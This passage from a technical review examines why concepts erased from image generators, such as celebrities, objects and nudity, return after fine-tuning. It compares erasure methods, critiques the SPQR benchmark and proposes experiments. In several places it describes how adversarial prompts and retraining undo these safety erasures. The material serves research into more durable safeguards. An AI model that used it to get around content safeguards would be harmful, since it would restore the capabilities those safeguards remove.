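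Such overlap would explain the celebrity results. Portraits of other people surely vary along many of the directions that distinguish Andrew Garfield's face, while pictures of lobsters vary along fewer. Stronger resurgence after in-domain training would fit this explanation, but the repair argument also predicts it without assuming any overlap.

#### What one matrix can't contain

The repaired model still cannot store a dormant concept, because it is a single matrix. Once an edit has set the weights in $\mathcal{C}$, they are identical to those of a model that never saw the concept, and later training changes both models in the same way. The linear model therefore predicts that erasure is as durable as training from scratch without the concept. The image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* contradict this prediction, since only the unlearned ones regained the forgotten pictures.

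Fazel and colleagues could directly compare edited embeddings with ones retrained without the deleted facts, because their embeddings take little compute to retrain. The retrained embedding regained some of the deleted facts, since facts in a graph predict one another, but the edited embedding regained much more. With GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method, the excess was 76% of the erased knowledge on one standard graph, under the harshest of 48 training settings. Shared directions explain the part that both embeddings regained, but the excess also depends on the edit being undone.

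In image generators, gradient overlap can explain why training on Carter shifts the weights used to draw Garfield. But the details of Garfield's face must already be in the network, as in the first explanation.

Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar claim holds for nonlinear models, which include every image generator in practical use. They also say that overlap alone doesn't account for the size of the effect.

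### Measuring overlap in a real generator

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of measurement needed to test this explanation, but in a language model. The researchers took a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets and tested whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. One dataset contained other facts about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording as the test questions.

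Shared wording brought back far more of the forgotten names than a shared subject did. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (training the model to raise its loss on the forgotten answers), fine-tuning on the name questions restored the names within a few steps, while fine-tuning on other facts about the ten authors restored none, even after many steps. For all three unlearning methods tested, the unlearned model's gradients from the name questions were also more closely aligned with those from the forgotten answers than the gradients from the other facts were.

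Their explanation, which resembles the repair argument, is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock sentence around each name, and fine-tuning on the same sentence restored it. The celebrity experiments on Stable Diffusion also reused "A portrait of", so some of the overlap there may come from captions rather than faces. Yoon and colleagues compared only a few datasets, so their result shows that gradient similarity and recovery are correlated, but not how strongly.

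A similar test for Stable Diffusion would compute two gradients of the ordinary noise-prediction loss at the erased weights. The first, $g_{\text{new}}$, uses the fine-tuning images, and the second, $g_{\text{concept}}$, uses images of the erased concept with its name in the prompt. The test would then measure the cosine similarity between them.

A positive value means that a small training step on the new pictures also makes the model better at drawing the erased concept. (The condition in *The Illusion of Unlearning* has the opposite sign because it uses the loss that erasure minimised.) The sign is essential because two gradients that point in exactly opposite directions overlap completely as subspaces, even though a small step that improves one task would worsen the other. $\gamma$ has no sign, so it can't distinguish this case from one where the gradients point the same way. *Alignment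 Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also makes the return of knowledge in language models depend on the sign of such a coupling.

To compare whole subspaces, researchers could average the overlap instead of taking its smallest value. Li and colleagues used such an average on Stable Diffusion's attention heads. They found the $r$ main directions of each head's output before and after fine-tuning, collected them in matrices $U_0$ and $U_1$, and computed $\|U_0^TU_1\|^2/r$. This is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are entirely at right angles. The same formula would also work for comparing an erased concept with a set of fine-tuning gradients.

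Any such figure needs a baseline, because random directions also overlap. A thousand random gradients in Stable Diffusion's image network would capture about a millionth of the squared length of any given direction, so accidental overlap is almost certainly present but negligible. If overlap matters in Stable Diffusion, it must come from features that the pictures share.

The more demanding baseline is a face that the generator has never seen. Training on portraits of Carter probably makes a damaged model slightly better at every face, so $g_{\text{new}}$ should align somewhat with the gradient for a stranger's face. Since no one expects the stranger's face to appear, only the extra alignment with Garfield's gradient could explain why Garfield returns.

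A single measurement before fine-tuning may also mislead. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that in language models, fine-tuning can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and then curve into them. In image classifiers, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compared a one-step alignment measure with the final recovery of forgotten classes and found no consistent relationship. One unlearning method had fairly strong alignment for some classes and little recovery, while another had alignment near zero and more recovery. Fazel and colleagues used models simple enough to calculate the coupling between facts, but the correlation between predicted and actual recovery was still only 0.53, and the rank correlation was 0.21. The cosine should therefore be measured repeatedly during training, on several erasure methods and several sets of pictures. If overlap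 drives resurgence, it should be high for ESD, where the erased celebrities came back, and low for UCE, where they hardly did.

That would still be a correlation. To test whether the overlap is the cause, one could recompute $g_{\text{concept}}$ at each fine-tuning step and remove the part of the gradient that points along it. A control run would remove an equally large part in some other direction. If the faces return in the control run but not in the main one, the overlap causes their return. If they return in both, something else can bring them back. This second result is plausible, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that language models lose their safety training even without a subset of fine-tuning samples whose gradients conflict with it. Projection-based defences also block certain directions, but they choose them before the fine-tuning pictures are known.

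## Which erasure methods hold up under fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on the same portraits of other people, models could again generate nearly all of the celebrities erased with ESD, but almost none of those erased with UCE. Resurgence may therefore be a flaw of particular methods, which developers can avoid by choosing a better one. UCE computes its edit from a formula, while ESD trains the model, so Suriyakumar and colleagues suggested that closed-form edits last longer than trained ones.

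EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn, the three methods added in 2025, fit that suggestion. All three train the model, and the concepts they erased mostly returned. The scores are again the share of images showing the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
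| Scissorhands | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |

EraseDiff is the clearest case of resurgence. It removed automobiles, ships and birds almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning the model generated them in 99.5% of images. A near-perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the score afterwards.

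Milder fine-tuning can't explain UCE's advantage on celebrities, since the group fully fine-tuned the UCE model but used only LoRA for most of the other methods.

### Named people and objects

*The Illusion of Unlearning* covers enough concepts to check whether this order holds elsewhere. The table below shows what share of the lost ability returned after fine-tuning on all ten concepts, calculated from the paper's classifier scores.

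| Erased concept | UCE | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 10% | 15% | 55% | 4% |
| Dog | 5% | 29% | 100% | 22% |
| Pikachu | 2% | 22% | 39% | – |
| Brad Pitt | 31% | 45% | 78% | – |
| Angelina Jolie | 3% | 6% | 52% | – |
| Lionel Messi | 26% | 23% | 75% | – |
| Nudity | – | 68% | 69% | 64% |

ESD lost the most for every person and object. UCE lost the least of the first three methods in five of the six rows and tied with MACE on Messi. The celebrity rows are the noisiest, because the classifier recognised Brad Pitt in only 68% of the original model's images and still detected Jolie in 34% of the UCE model's images before any fine-tuning.

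Two other groups also found that UCE held up better than ESD. Li and colleagues erased guns and then used DreamBooth to teach each model a particular dog from four photographs. The share of images with a gun rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE. These figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images each, so UCE's rise may be a single image. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, the share of images in Van Gogh's style rose from about 5% to a peak of 71% with ESD-u, and from 11% to a peak of 24% with UCE. Receler did better than both, with no Van Gogh at any stage and a peak of 20% for the golf ball.

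The results for style are less settled than those for people and objects, mainly because UCE doesn't always erase style. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the UCE model produced Picasso's style in 51% of images before fine-tuning and 70% after. SalUn and EraseDiff had erased more of it, with 23% and 19% before fine-tuning, but both were above 50% afterward.

### Nudity breaks the order

On nudity, MACE and Receler, which had looked durable, did about as badly as ESD. Fine-tuning raised MACE's score to 70%, Receler's to 61%, and ESD's from 24% to 73%. As measured by the classifier, roughly two thirds of the nudity each method had removed came back. Most of it returned early. After four of the ten fine-tuning concepts, the scores were 68% for MACE, 53% for Receler and 76% for ESD.

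George and colleagues report no nudity score for UCE, but Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened UCE's erasure more than ESD's. The share of UCE's images with nudity rose from 0.28 to between 0.53 and 0.58, depending on the fine-tuning, while ESD's share started at 0.44 and ended between 0.34 and 0.57. But Li and colleagues count an image as containing nudity even if the detector finds only exposed feet, armpits or a bare belly, so a sleeveless dress or sandals could raise the score. The increase for UCE therefore doesn't necessarily mean that explicit images doubled.

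In the same study, UCE gave little protection against prompts chosen to bring out nudity, even before fine-tuning. The researchers' searches for such prompts succeeded 86% of the time. Against Co-Erasing, a trained method that uses pictures of the concept as well as its name, the searches succeeded 12% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% after DreamBooth training on the dog.

UCE's apparent stability on violence, hate, harassment and self-harm is also weak evidence of lasting erasure, because most of its images were already unsafe before fine-tuning. In tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, the unsafe share was about 65% before fine-tuning for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and 67% and 72%, respectively, afterwards.

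UCE probably removes so little unsafe content because it edits what particular words do. A model needs the name "Andrew Garfield" to draw him, so redirecting the name blocks nearly every way of generating his face. But many prompts produce nudity or violence without naming it, and editing the word doesn't affect those prompts. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly describe UCE as very effective for concepts localised to the words themselves. UCE's focus on words doesn't explain why its erasure of names survives fine-tuning, since MACE and ESD were also given names to erase and did worse.

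### Which layers the erasure changes

One possible explanation is that UCE edits only the cross-attention layers. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested which layers matter by using ESD to erase one celebrity and Iron Man, training all the weights, only the cross-attention weights, or everything except cross-attention. Training the cross-attention weights reduced resurgence, and training the other weights as well reduced it only slightly more.

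Aladawi and colleagues report similar results. The golf ball returned later with ESD-x, the cross-attention version, than with ESD-u, and it peaked lower, at 55% of images compared with 75%. For Van Gogh, the peaks were 19% with ESD-x and 71% with ESD-u. They propose that ESD-u is fragile because it edits the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, so the gradients can directly reverse the edit. But full fine-tuning updates the cross-attention weights too, so by that argument ESD-x should be just as vulnerable.

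A further test gives more direct evidence against the argument that UCE holds up because fine-tuning misses the layers it edits. Suriyakumar and colleagues took models from which UCE had erased 5, 10 or 100 celebrities and fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which are the ones UCE edits. The detector recognised the erased celebrities in at most 0.4% of portraits, about the same as before fine-tuning.

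Location can't be the whole explanation either, because ESD-x and MACE also work on cross-attention, and the concepts they erased partly returned. The evidence supports only the claim that ESD's erasures of names, objects and one painter's style last longer when made in cross-attention than elsewhere. Neither group made this comparison for nudity, for which ESD's designers recommended ESD-u.

Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, trains the model away from the concept much as ESD does, but it freezes the 30 attention heads in these layers that change least when someone fine-tunes the original model. They reasoned that fine-tuning would first reverse any erasure stored in those heads. Fine-tuning on the dog raised the share of gun images from 0 to 0.34 with no heads frozen, but only to 0.06 with the 30 stable heads frozen.

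The controls weaken this reasoning, though. Freezing 30 random heads gave a final score of 0.04, and so did freezing the 30 *least* stable heads. SHACE did have the lowest score under adversarial prompts after fine-tuning, 0.16 compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for the controls, but it had also started lowest, and the increases were similar for all three. Freezing some heads seems to help a lot, while the choice of heads makes little difference to how much of the concept returns. With so few images, the tests could easily have missed a small advantage from freezing the stable heads.

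### How many concepts a method erases at once

Resurgence after erasure with ESD grew with the number of celebrities erased, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same when they erased one, three and five objects. The other six methods, including the three added in 2025, showed no such effect.

The paper attributes ESD's result to a harder erasure task, but training time may also explain it. ESD's designers used 1,000 steps to erase one concept. If a run of the same length covers 100 people, each gets about ten steps, so ESD may have only weakly erased each face. Repeating the test with the number of steps per person held constant would separate the two explanations.

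A developer who compares methods on a single concept could therefore misjudge ESD. The group could not extend the test to fictional characters, because erasing more than one badly damaged the model's pictures of other characters.

### The SPQR benchmark

The comparisons so far use different models, prompts and training runs. In November 2025, Alam and colleagues introduced SPQR, a benchmark that puts eleven methods through the same procedure, and they revised it in 2026. In the main test, they erase harmful content from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tune the whole image network on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard image collection. Each method gets four scores:

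- *Safety* is one minus the share of harmful images before fine-tuning, as judged by NudeNet and a second classifier, LLaVA-Guard.
- *Prompt adherence* is the CLIP score on harmless prompts.
- *Quality* is based on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Alam and colleagues rescale it so that the best method in the comparison gets about 0.95 and the worst about 0.05.
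- *Robustness* measures how much the harm changes after fine-tuning.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one low score can reduce it sharply. In the first version, the CLIP score sharply reduced every method's overall score, because it is only about 0.3 even for good images. RECE ranked first in that version with 0.608. The revised version rescales prompt adherence, and UCE's overall score on Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 0.606 to 0.945 although its safety, quality and robustness scores had not changed.

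#### What the robustness score means

The robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the harm after fine-tuning minus the harm before it. Solving for the change gives

$$\Delta h = \ln\frac{1-R}{R}$$

A method whose safety doesn't change under fine-tuning scores 0.5 out of 1, and a higher score means that fine-tuning made the model safer. The safety formula divides harm by 100, so $\Delta h$ should be in percentage points. The table converts the published scores on that assumption and adds the change in FID, where a negative number means better pictures.

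| Method | Harm before | Robustness | Change in harm (points) | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2% | 0.980 | −3.9 | −1 |
| UCE | 7.4% | 0.942 | −2.8 | −11 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 | −217 |
| SalUn | 0.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 | −54 |
| ESD | 6.4% | 0.684 | −0.8 | −5 |
| SPM | 8.0% | 0.684 | −0.8 | −8 |
| MACE | 0.4% | 0.657 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4% | 0.477 | +0.1 | −102 |
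| STEREO | 0.8% | 0.383 | +0.5 | −15 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6% | 0.159 | +1.7 | −57 |
| FMN | 11.6% | 0.149 | +1.7 | −64 |

Forget-Me-Not (FMN) erases a concept by weakening the cross-attention it receives. It has the worst score, and by this conversion its share of harmful images rose from 11.6% to about 13.3%. AdvUnlearn's rose from 10.6% to about 12.3%. Seven of the eleven models became safer in this test, although Alam and colleagues write of a "general safety collapse". Even the worst failures were much smaller than the 49-point rise in nudity that *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports for ESD.

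The published numbers are also inconsistent. MACE starts with 0.4% harmful images, so a drop of 0.6 points would make the percentage negative, and SalUn has the same problem. Either Alam and colleagues measured safety and robustness on different prompts, or they didn't apply one of the formulas as printed. The conversion therefore shows the size of the changes only roughly, but the direction of each change follows from the formula whatever the unit.

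Methods that leave some harm behind can score higher under this formula. If a model starts with 0.4% harm, removing all of it would raise the score to just 0.60. RECE starts with 6.2%, so it has far more room to improve. Its score of 0.980 shows that fine-tuning on COCO made the model safer, but this may be an effect of the photographs and have little to do with RECE. Fine-tuning the original Stable Diffusion on the same photographs would show how much harm they remove alone. Large increases in harm are hard to tell apart because they all score close to zero. A rise of 5 percentage points gives 0.007, and a rise of 50 gives a number indistinguishable from zero.

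#### Other prompts and other generators

RECE ranked first on ViSU, the prompt dataset used for the main results, as well as on I2P and on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts are designed to get around erasure. AdvUnlearn was last or second to last on all three. ESD's score, by contrast, fell from 0.684 on ViSU to 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell, which corresponds to a 3.9-point rise in harm. UCE's score fell less, from 0.942 to 0.384, which corresponds to a rise in harm of about half a point.

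AdvUnlearn does poorly even though it trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts. It searches for prompts that revive the erased concept, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and resistance to such prompts need not protect against that. RECE and Receler also search for inputs that revive the concept, and they are among the more durable methods, so such a search doesn't predict whether a method will hold up under fine-tuning.

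A more specific reason may be where AdvUnlearn makes its edit. In its most robust form, it edits the text encoder, while the main SPQR test trains only the image network. If Alam and colleagues used that form, fine-tuning never changed the edited weights. The image network could still have learned to produce harmful content from the text encoder's altered output, without undoing the edit.

The gap between UCE and ESD also appears in other generators. These are the robustness scores after fine-tuning on the same general photographs:

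| Generator | UCE | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.942 | 0.684 | 0.159 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.937 | 0.688 | 0.167 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.861 | 0.603 | 0.179 |
| FLUX | 0.910 | 0.682 | – |

FLUX has a different architecture from the Stable Diffusion models in the table, so this is evidence that the order isn't specific to one old network. But every score for ESD is above 0.5. Both methods held up on these photographs, and UCE's model just improved more.

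Alam and colleagues also repeated the erasure after fine-tuning. This restored 86% of the original safety for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. They take this as a sign that durable methods are also easier to reapply. But RECE's robustness score implies that it had lost no safety in that setting, so it is unclear what the second erasure restored.

### Reasons for the difference

Across the studies, UCE consistently holds up better than ESD for named people and objects. MACE falls between them in the two studies that tested all three on such concepts. RECE may hold up even better than UCE, but the only evidence for this is from SPQR. No ranking is reliable for nudity. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, every method that had removed much of the nudity lost most of its effect after fine-tuning.

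UCE's protection must come from what its loss is designed to do, such as redirecting the name itself, keeping the listed concepts unchanged, or leaving every other layer alone. Computing the weights with a formula can't by itself add protection. The formula gives the exact minimum of a quadratic loss, and ordinary training on the same loss would eventually reach the same weights, which would be equally durable.

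Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that MACE is more fragile than UCE because its closed-form step doesn't redirect the name and because it adds LoRA training. They favour the first explanation but tested neither. Fine-tuning a MACE model before its LoRA stage would reveal little, because the closed-form step alone erases too little. A better test would add MACE's LoRA stage to a model already edited with UCE, fine-tune the result, and check whether the erased faces return.

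Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute UCE's durability to an edit confined to the cross-attention layers, while Alam and colleagues attribute it to a safety signal spread across many layers, and contrast UCE with methods that rely on narrow, local changes. These explanations are nearly opposite, but both descriptions are partly true, since UCE edits only two matrices per cross-attention layer and those layers occur throughout the network. Because UCE fits both "localised" and "distributed", neither explanation helps much in predicting which methods will hold up. Alam and colleagues also attribute UCE's results to a "contrastive" objective, but UCE's published formula doesn't contain one.

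The repair explanation, that UCE leaves less damage to repair, is easier to test, and the FID column above allows a rough check. All four methods whose harm rose are among the six whose pictures improved most, and the five methods with the least to repair all became safer. EraseDiff and SalUn are exceptions, since their pictures improved greatly without any rise in harm. FID is also a crude measure here, because it covers everyday scenes and could miss damage to faces. A direct test would be to measure the noise-prediction loss on the fine-tuning pictures just before and just after erasure. If the repair explanation is right, that loss should rise much more with ESD than with UCE.

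All of these reasons could hold even if UCE removed no more of the concept than ESD did. Harmless training rarely seems to disturb UCE's edit, although Liu and Zhang largely undid it by deliberately retraining the model on the erased objects.

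## How data, learning rate and training method change the outcome

A developer chooses the erasure method, but whoever fine-tunes the model later chooses the pictures, the number of steps, the learning rate and which weights to train. These choices can greatly affect how much of an erased concept returns. After erasing nudity with ESD and fine-tuning on cartoons, Kim and colleagues found nudity in 12% to 40% of test images, depending on the cartoons and on whether they used LoRA or full training. But most experiments change several settings at once, so it is often hard to tell which one made the difference.

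### Similar and dissimilar pictures

In the first version of their paper, Suriyakumar and colleagues took fine-tuning concepts from the same domain as the erased concept and sorted them into thirds by CLIP similarity to it. Resurgence showed no trend across the thirds, but out-of-domain data brought back much less of the erased concept. An erased celebrity therefore resurged more after fine-tuning on pictures of people than on pictures of objects, and the choice of people apparently made no difference.

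That fits the gradient-overlap explanation, since all portraits train features that faces share. But the captions may also matter, because the celebrity captions shared the wording "A portrait of" with the test prompts, while the object captions used "a photo of the [object]". Fine-tuning on lobster pictures captioned "A portrait of a lobster" would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the pictures. Wording may also help explain why erased ships and automobiles returned after training on trout and roses, since the captions and test prompts in that task shared a wording too.

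Kim and colleagues used three cartoon datasets that differ in how close they come to nudity. Pokémon has no people, *Naruto* does, and Danbooru is partly suggestive. The table shows the share of images with exposed body parts. "Full" and "LoRA" describe both the erasure and the later fine-tuning.

| Erasure | Before | Pokémon | *Naruto* | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
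| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |

The order is the same for all four erased models, and the group concluded that resurgence is stronger when the data are more similar to the erased concept. After fine-tuning on Danbooru, nudity appeared even on prompts with no sexual content. On these prompts, the share of images with nudity rose from 1% to 19% for SDD with LoRA, compared with 14% for the original model before any fine-tuning.

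The Danbooru result has two possible explanations besides similarity. An erased model might learn some nudity from suggestive pictures. The last row of the table can't rule this out, because the original model could already draw nudity and had little to learn. Danbooru might also disturb any erasure more than the other sets do, since its pictures come from many artists. With full fine-tuning after ESD, it brought back the most nudity, but also the most of Van Gogh's style, which has no obvious connection to Japanese-style illustrations, and the most of other harmful content. With LoRA, *Naruto* brought back slightly more of the last two than Danbooru did.

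The ten-stage runs in *The Illusion of Unlearning* also help test the effect of similarity, because they almost certainly began with the concepts nearest to the erased one. If similarity were the main factor, most of the return should come early. It did for all eight concepts erased with ESD, where more than half of the eventual rise in the classifier's score came within the first four stages. Concepts erased with MACE often did not follow this pattern. Brad Pitt's score was 0.04 after erasure, 0.07 after four stages, 0.10 after seven and 0.33 after ten. Pikachu's scores at the same points were 0.03, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.24. Like the dog erased with MACE, both concepts returned mostly during the last three stages, when the fine-tuning concepts were least similar to the erased one. Perhaps a concept erased with MACE returns only after a certain amount of training, regardless of what the training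 images show.

To keep the amount of earlier training from confounding the comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate fresh copy of the erased model on each of the ten concepts. They counted the epochs until the CLIP score for the erased concept came within 0.02 of the original model's, stopping at 91 epochs if it had not. With 50 images per concept, 91 epochs amounts to 4,550 image viewings, more than the 4,000 in a whole ten-stage run.

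This count is weak because it relies on the CLIP score alone, which can recover even if the concept doesn't return. After Receler erased the golf ball, the ten-stage run raised the CLIP score from 0.24 to 0.30, most of the way to the original 0.33, yet the classifier found a golf ball in only 4% of images. The test prompts included "Golf ball in sand bunker" and "Golf ball on windy fairway", so a model can match them better just by improving its sand and grass. Training on driving ranges would improve these faster than training on piano keyboards. A low count for a nearby concept might therefore reflect better golf courses rather than the return of golf balls.

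### Languages and domains

Alam and colleagues varied the data more widely in SPQR. They fully fine-tuned each erased model on the COCO photographs with English captions, on sets of about 5,000 COCO pictures with captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, and on artistic pictures and medical images. The table gives robustness scores for five of the methods. A score of 0.5 again means no change, and lower scores mean more harmful output.

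| Method | English | Arabic | Spanish | French | Hindi | Artistic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.227 | 0.398 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.756 | 0.209 | 0.439 | 0.769 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.979 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.606 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.506 | 0.677 | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.742 | 0.951 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.605 | 0.786 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.769 | 0.941 |

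Nine of the eleven methods scored lower on average with the four translated sets than with English. The pictures come from the same collection, so the captions are the likely cause. ESD scored 0.684 with English captions and 0.227 with Arabic ones. These scores imply that harmful output fell by about 0.8 percentage points after training with English captions and rose by about 1.2 points after training with Arabic ones, a difference of only about two images in a hundred.

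A score of 0.5 means no change, however, so UCE's drop from 0.942 to 0.506 shows that training with English captions improved its safety, while training with Arabic captions left its erasure almost unchanged. Training didn't weaken RECE's erasure either, since its score stayed above 0.5 in every language.

The effect of language may come from the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned mainly from English captions. An Arabic caption therefore probably gives the image network little information about the picture. Training on such pairs could weaken the network's response to text in general, including whatever response the erasure had set up. If so, English captions shuffled at random among the pictures should do as much damage as Arabic ones. But the same drop appears with newer generators. ESD's average across the four languages was between 0.29 and 0.33 on all five generators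 the group tested, including FLUX, which has a different text encoder.

Single entries in the table are less reliable than the averages. SPM scored 0.756 with French captions and 0.246 with Spanish ones, and it is hard to see why two such similar languages would have opposite effects. The listed settings include only one random seed, so chance may account for some of these gaps.

Medical pictures did the least damage overall. Nine of the eleven methods scored higher with them than with artistic pictures. This fits the finding that out-of-domain data bring back less of the erased content, since brain scans and chest X-rays have little in common with nudity or violence. However, thousands of training steps on scans might also make a model worse at drawing people, which would lower its harm score without protecting the erasure. Alam and colleagues write that all methods degrade more with generic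 or multilingual data than with domain-specific data. Their own scores contradict this for generic data, because ESD, SPM, UCE and RECE all scored better with the English photographs than their average across the artistic and medical sets.

### Number of images and steps

An erased concept can begin to return almost as soon as fine-tuning starts. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE and fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of other people. After 20 steps, the detector recognised the erased person in 12% of portraits. If each step used fewer than 13 pictures, the model had not yet seen the whole set. In a separate run of 1,000 steps on 50 pictures, the figure was 16%. More steps and more pictures each increased resurgence.

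Incomplete erasure may account for some of that 12%, but probably not most of it. With 100 celebrities erased, MACE's score rose from 4% to 39% over 1,000 steps. If those figures also roughly describe the ten-celebrity task, about a quarter of the increase happened in the first 2% of training.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models that had undergone erasure with ESD or SDD, using between 5 and 848 Pokémon pictures. At each training checkpoint they generated 1,000 images, 20 for each of 50 prompts consisting of a country's name and the word "body". With large sets, the share of unsafe images kept growing, reaching as much as 70% for SDD. With small sets, the share rose sooner but then levelled off or fell.

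The group attributes the later fall to overfitting, in which a model learns its few training pictures so thoroughly that it can draw little else. This is plausible because each step used four pictures, so over 5,000 steps the model saw each picture about 4,000 times in a set of 5, and about 24 times in a set of 848. A model that draws a Pokémon for every prompt will stop drawing nudity even though its erasure hasn't recovered.

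Comparing small and large training sets at a fixed number of steps confounds the variety of the pictures with how often the model trains on each one. Testing only the final checkpoint can also miss an earlier point when the erased concept was stronger. People who train on five pictures generally stop early to avoid overfitting, which may be when the erased concept is strongest. To judge the risk for them, researchers need to test the checkpoints that these people would keep.

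### Learning rate

Kim and colleagues also varied the learning rate on its own. Higher rates brought nudity back faster and lower rates delayed it, though they give no figures. They excluded runs at very low rates, which made training unstable or slowed the learning of new pictures. A low rate may delay the return of nudity only because it slows all learning. A user who wants the new style would then train for longer, which makes the delay less reassuring.

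Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for several representative methods, kept the other settings fixed, and measured robustness once training had converged. Robustness declined smoothly as the rate rose, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. UCE stayed comparatively stable, while the others lost more at the highest rate. The range spans two orders of magnitude and the benchmark's own rate, 0.0001, is at the top, although the paper describes the range as one order of magnitude with the benchmark's rate in the middle. The main scores therefore come from the harshest training in this range, at ten times the rate that Kim and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

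A smooth decline also doesn't quite fit the robustness formula, under which a model's score should approach 0.5 at very low learning rates because training hardly changes the model. ESD scored 0.684 at the highest rate with the general photographs. If it scored even higher at lower rates, training at those rates must have improved the model's safety more than training at the highest rate did. That could happen if training on everyday photographs first reduces harmful output and then begins to undo the erasure. Training each model until convergence might also have allowed more steps at the low rates.

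Li and colleagues, who suspect that an erased model is safe only at its exact weights, also treat fine-tuning settings as important. Their defence, ResAlign, prepares a model for a range of simulated configurations. Robustness across a range helps developers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

#### Why the number of steps matters as much as the rate

The learning rate can't determine by itself how far the weights move. With plain gradient descent, a run of $T$ steps at rate $\alpha$ changes the weights by

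$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. If the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction, with average size $g$, the weights move a distance of about $\alpha T g$. Doubling the rate and halving the number of steps leaves this the same.

The same holds if fine-tuning gradually repairs the effect of an erasure. Along a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the fraction of the erasure that remains after $T$ steps is

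$$(1-\alpha h)^T \approx e^{-\alpha h T}$$

when $\alpha h$ is small. Again only the product $\alpha T$ matters. A rate of 0.00001 for 1,000 steps should undo as much as a rate of 0.0001 for 100 steps.

The two runs would still differ in their noise. Each step uses only a few pictures, so its gradient has a random part. These random parts partly cancel across steps, so their combined effect grows with $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ rather than $\alpha T$. In the example, $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ is about 0.0003 for the slow run and 0.001 for the fast one, so the fast run moves about three times as far at random while making the same systematic progress.

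Three runs on the same erased model would separate these effects:

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

If C brings back as much as A, and B brings back more, then resurgence depends on total movement, and a low rate protects only in the way that less training would. If C brings back more than A, large steps add to resurgence by themselves. Two explanations of resurgence predict different results. If erasure is a delicate adjustment that any disturbance upsets, random wandering should matter and C should bring back more than A. If fine-tuning instead pulls the weights back in a particular direction, A and C should bring back about the same amount. Both groups trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the formulas are only approximate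 and an experimenter should also measure how far the weights actually moved.

Learning rate and number of steps don't explain why the results in SPQR differ so much from those of Kim and colleagues. With about 5,000 pictures, 16 per step and 10 to 20 epochs, a full SPQR run takes roughly 3,100 to 6,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Kim and colleagues used 5,000 steps at 0.00001, so the product of rate and steps is about 6 to 12 times larger in SPQR. Yet after erasure with ESD and full fine-tuning, nudity rose by an average of 16 percentage points in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, while harmful output in SPQR's general setting fell slightly. The difference must come from something else, such as the pictures, the test prompts or the concepts erased.

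### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Studies disagree on whether LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, disturbs an erasure less. Suriyakumar and colleagues at first found no clear difference between the two, and later found that only full fine-tuning brought erased concepts back after UCE. Kim and colleagues got their worst result with LoRA. In SPQR, LoRA looks safest for most erasure methods.

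Kim and colleagues' result is for a model that was trained on Pokémon after nudity had been erased with ESD. The table shows the share of generated images that NudeNet's classifier labeled unsafe.

| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

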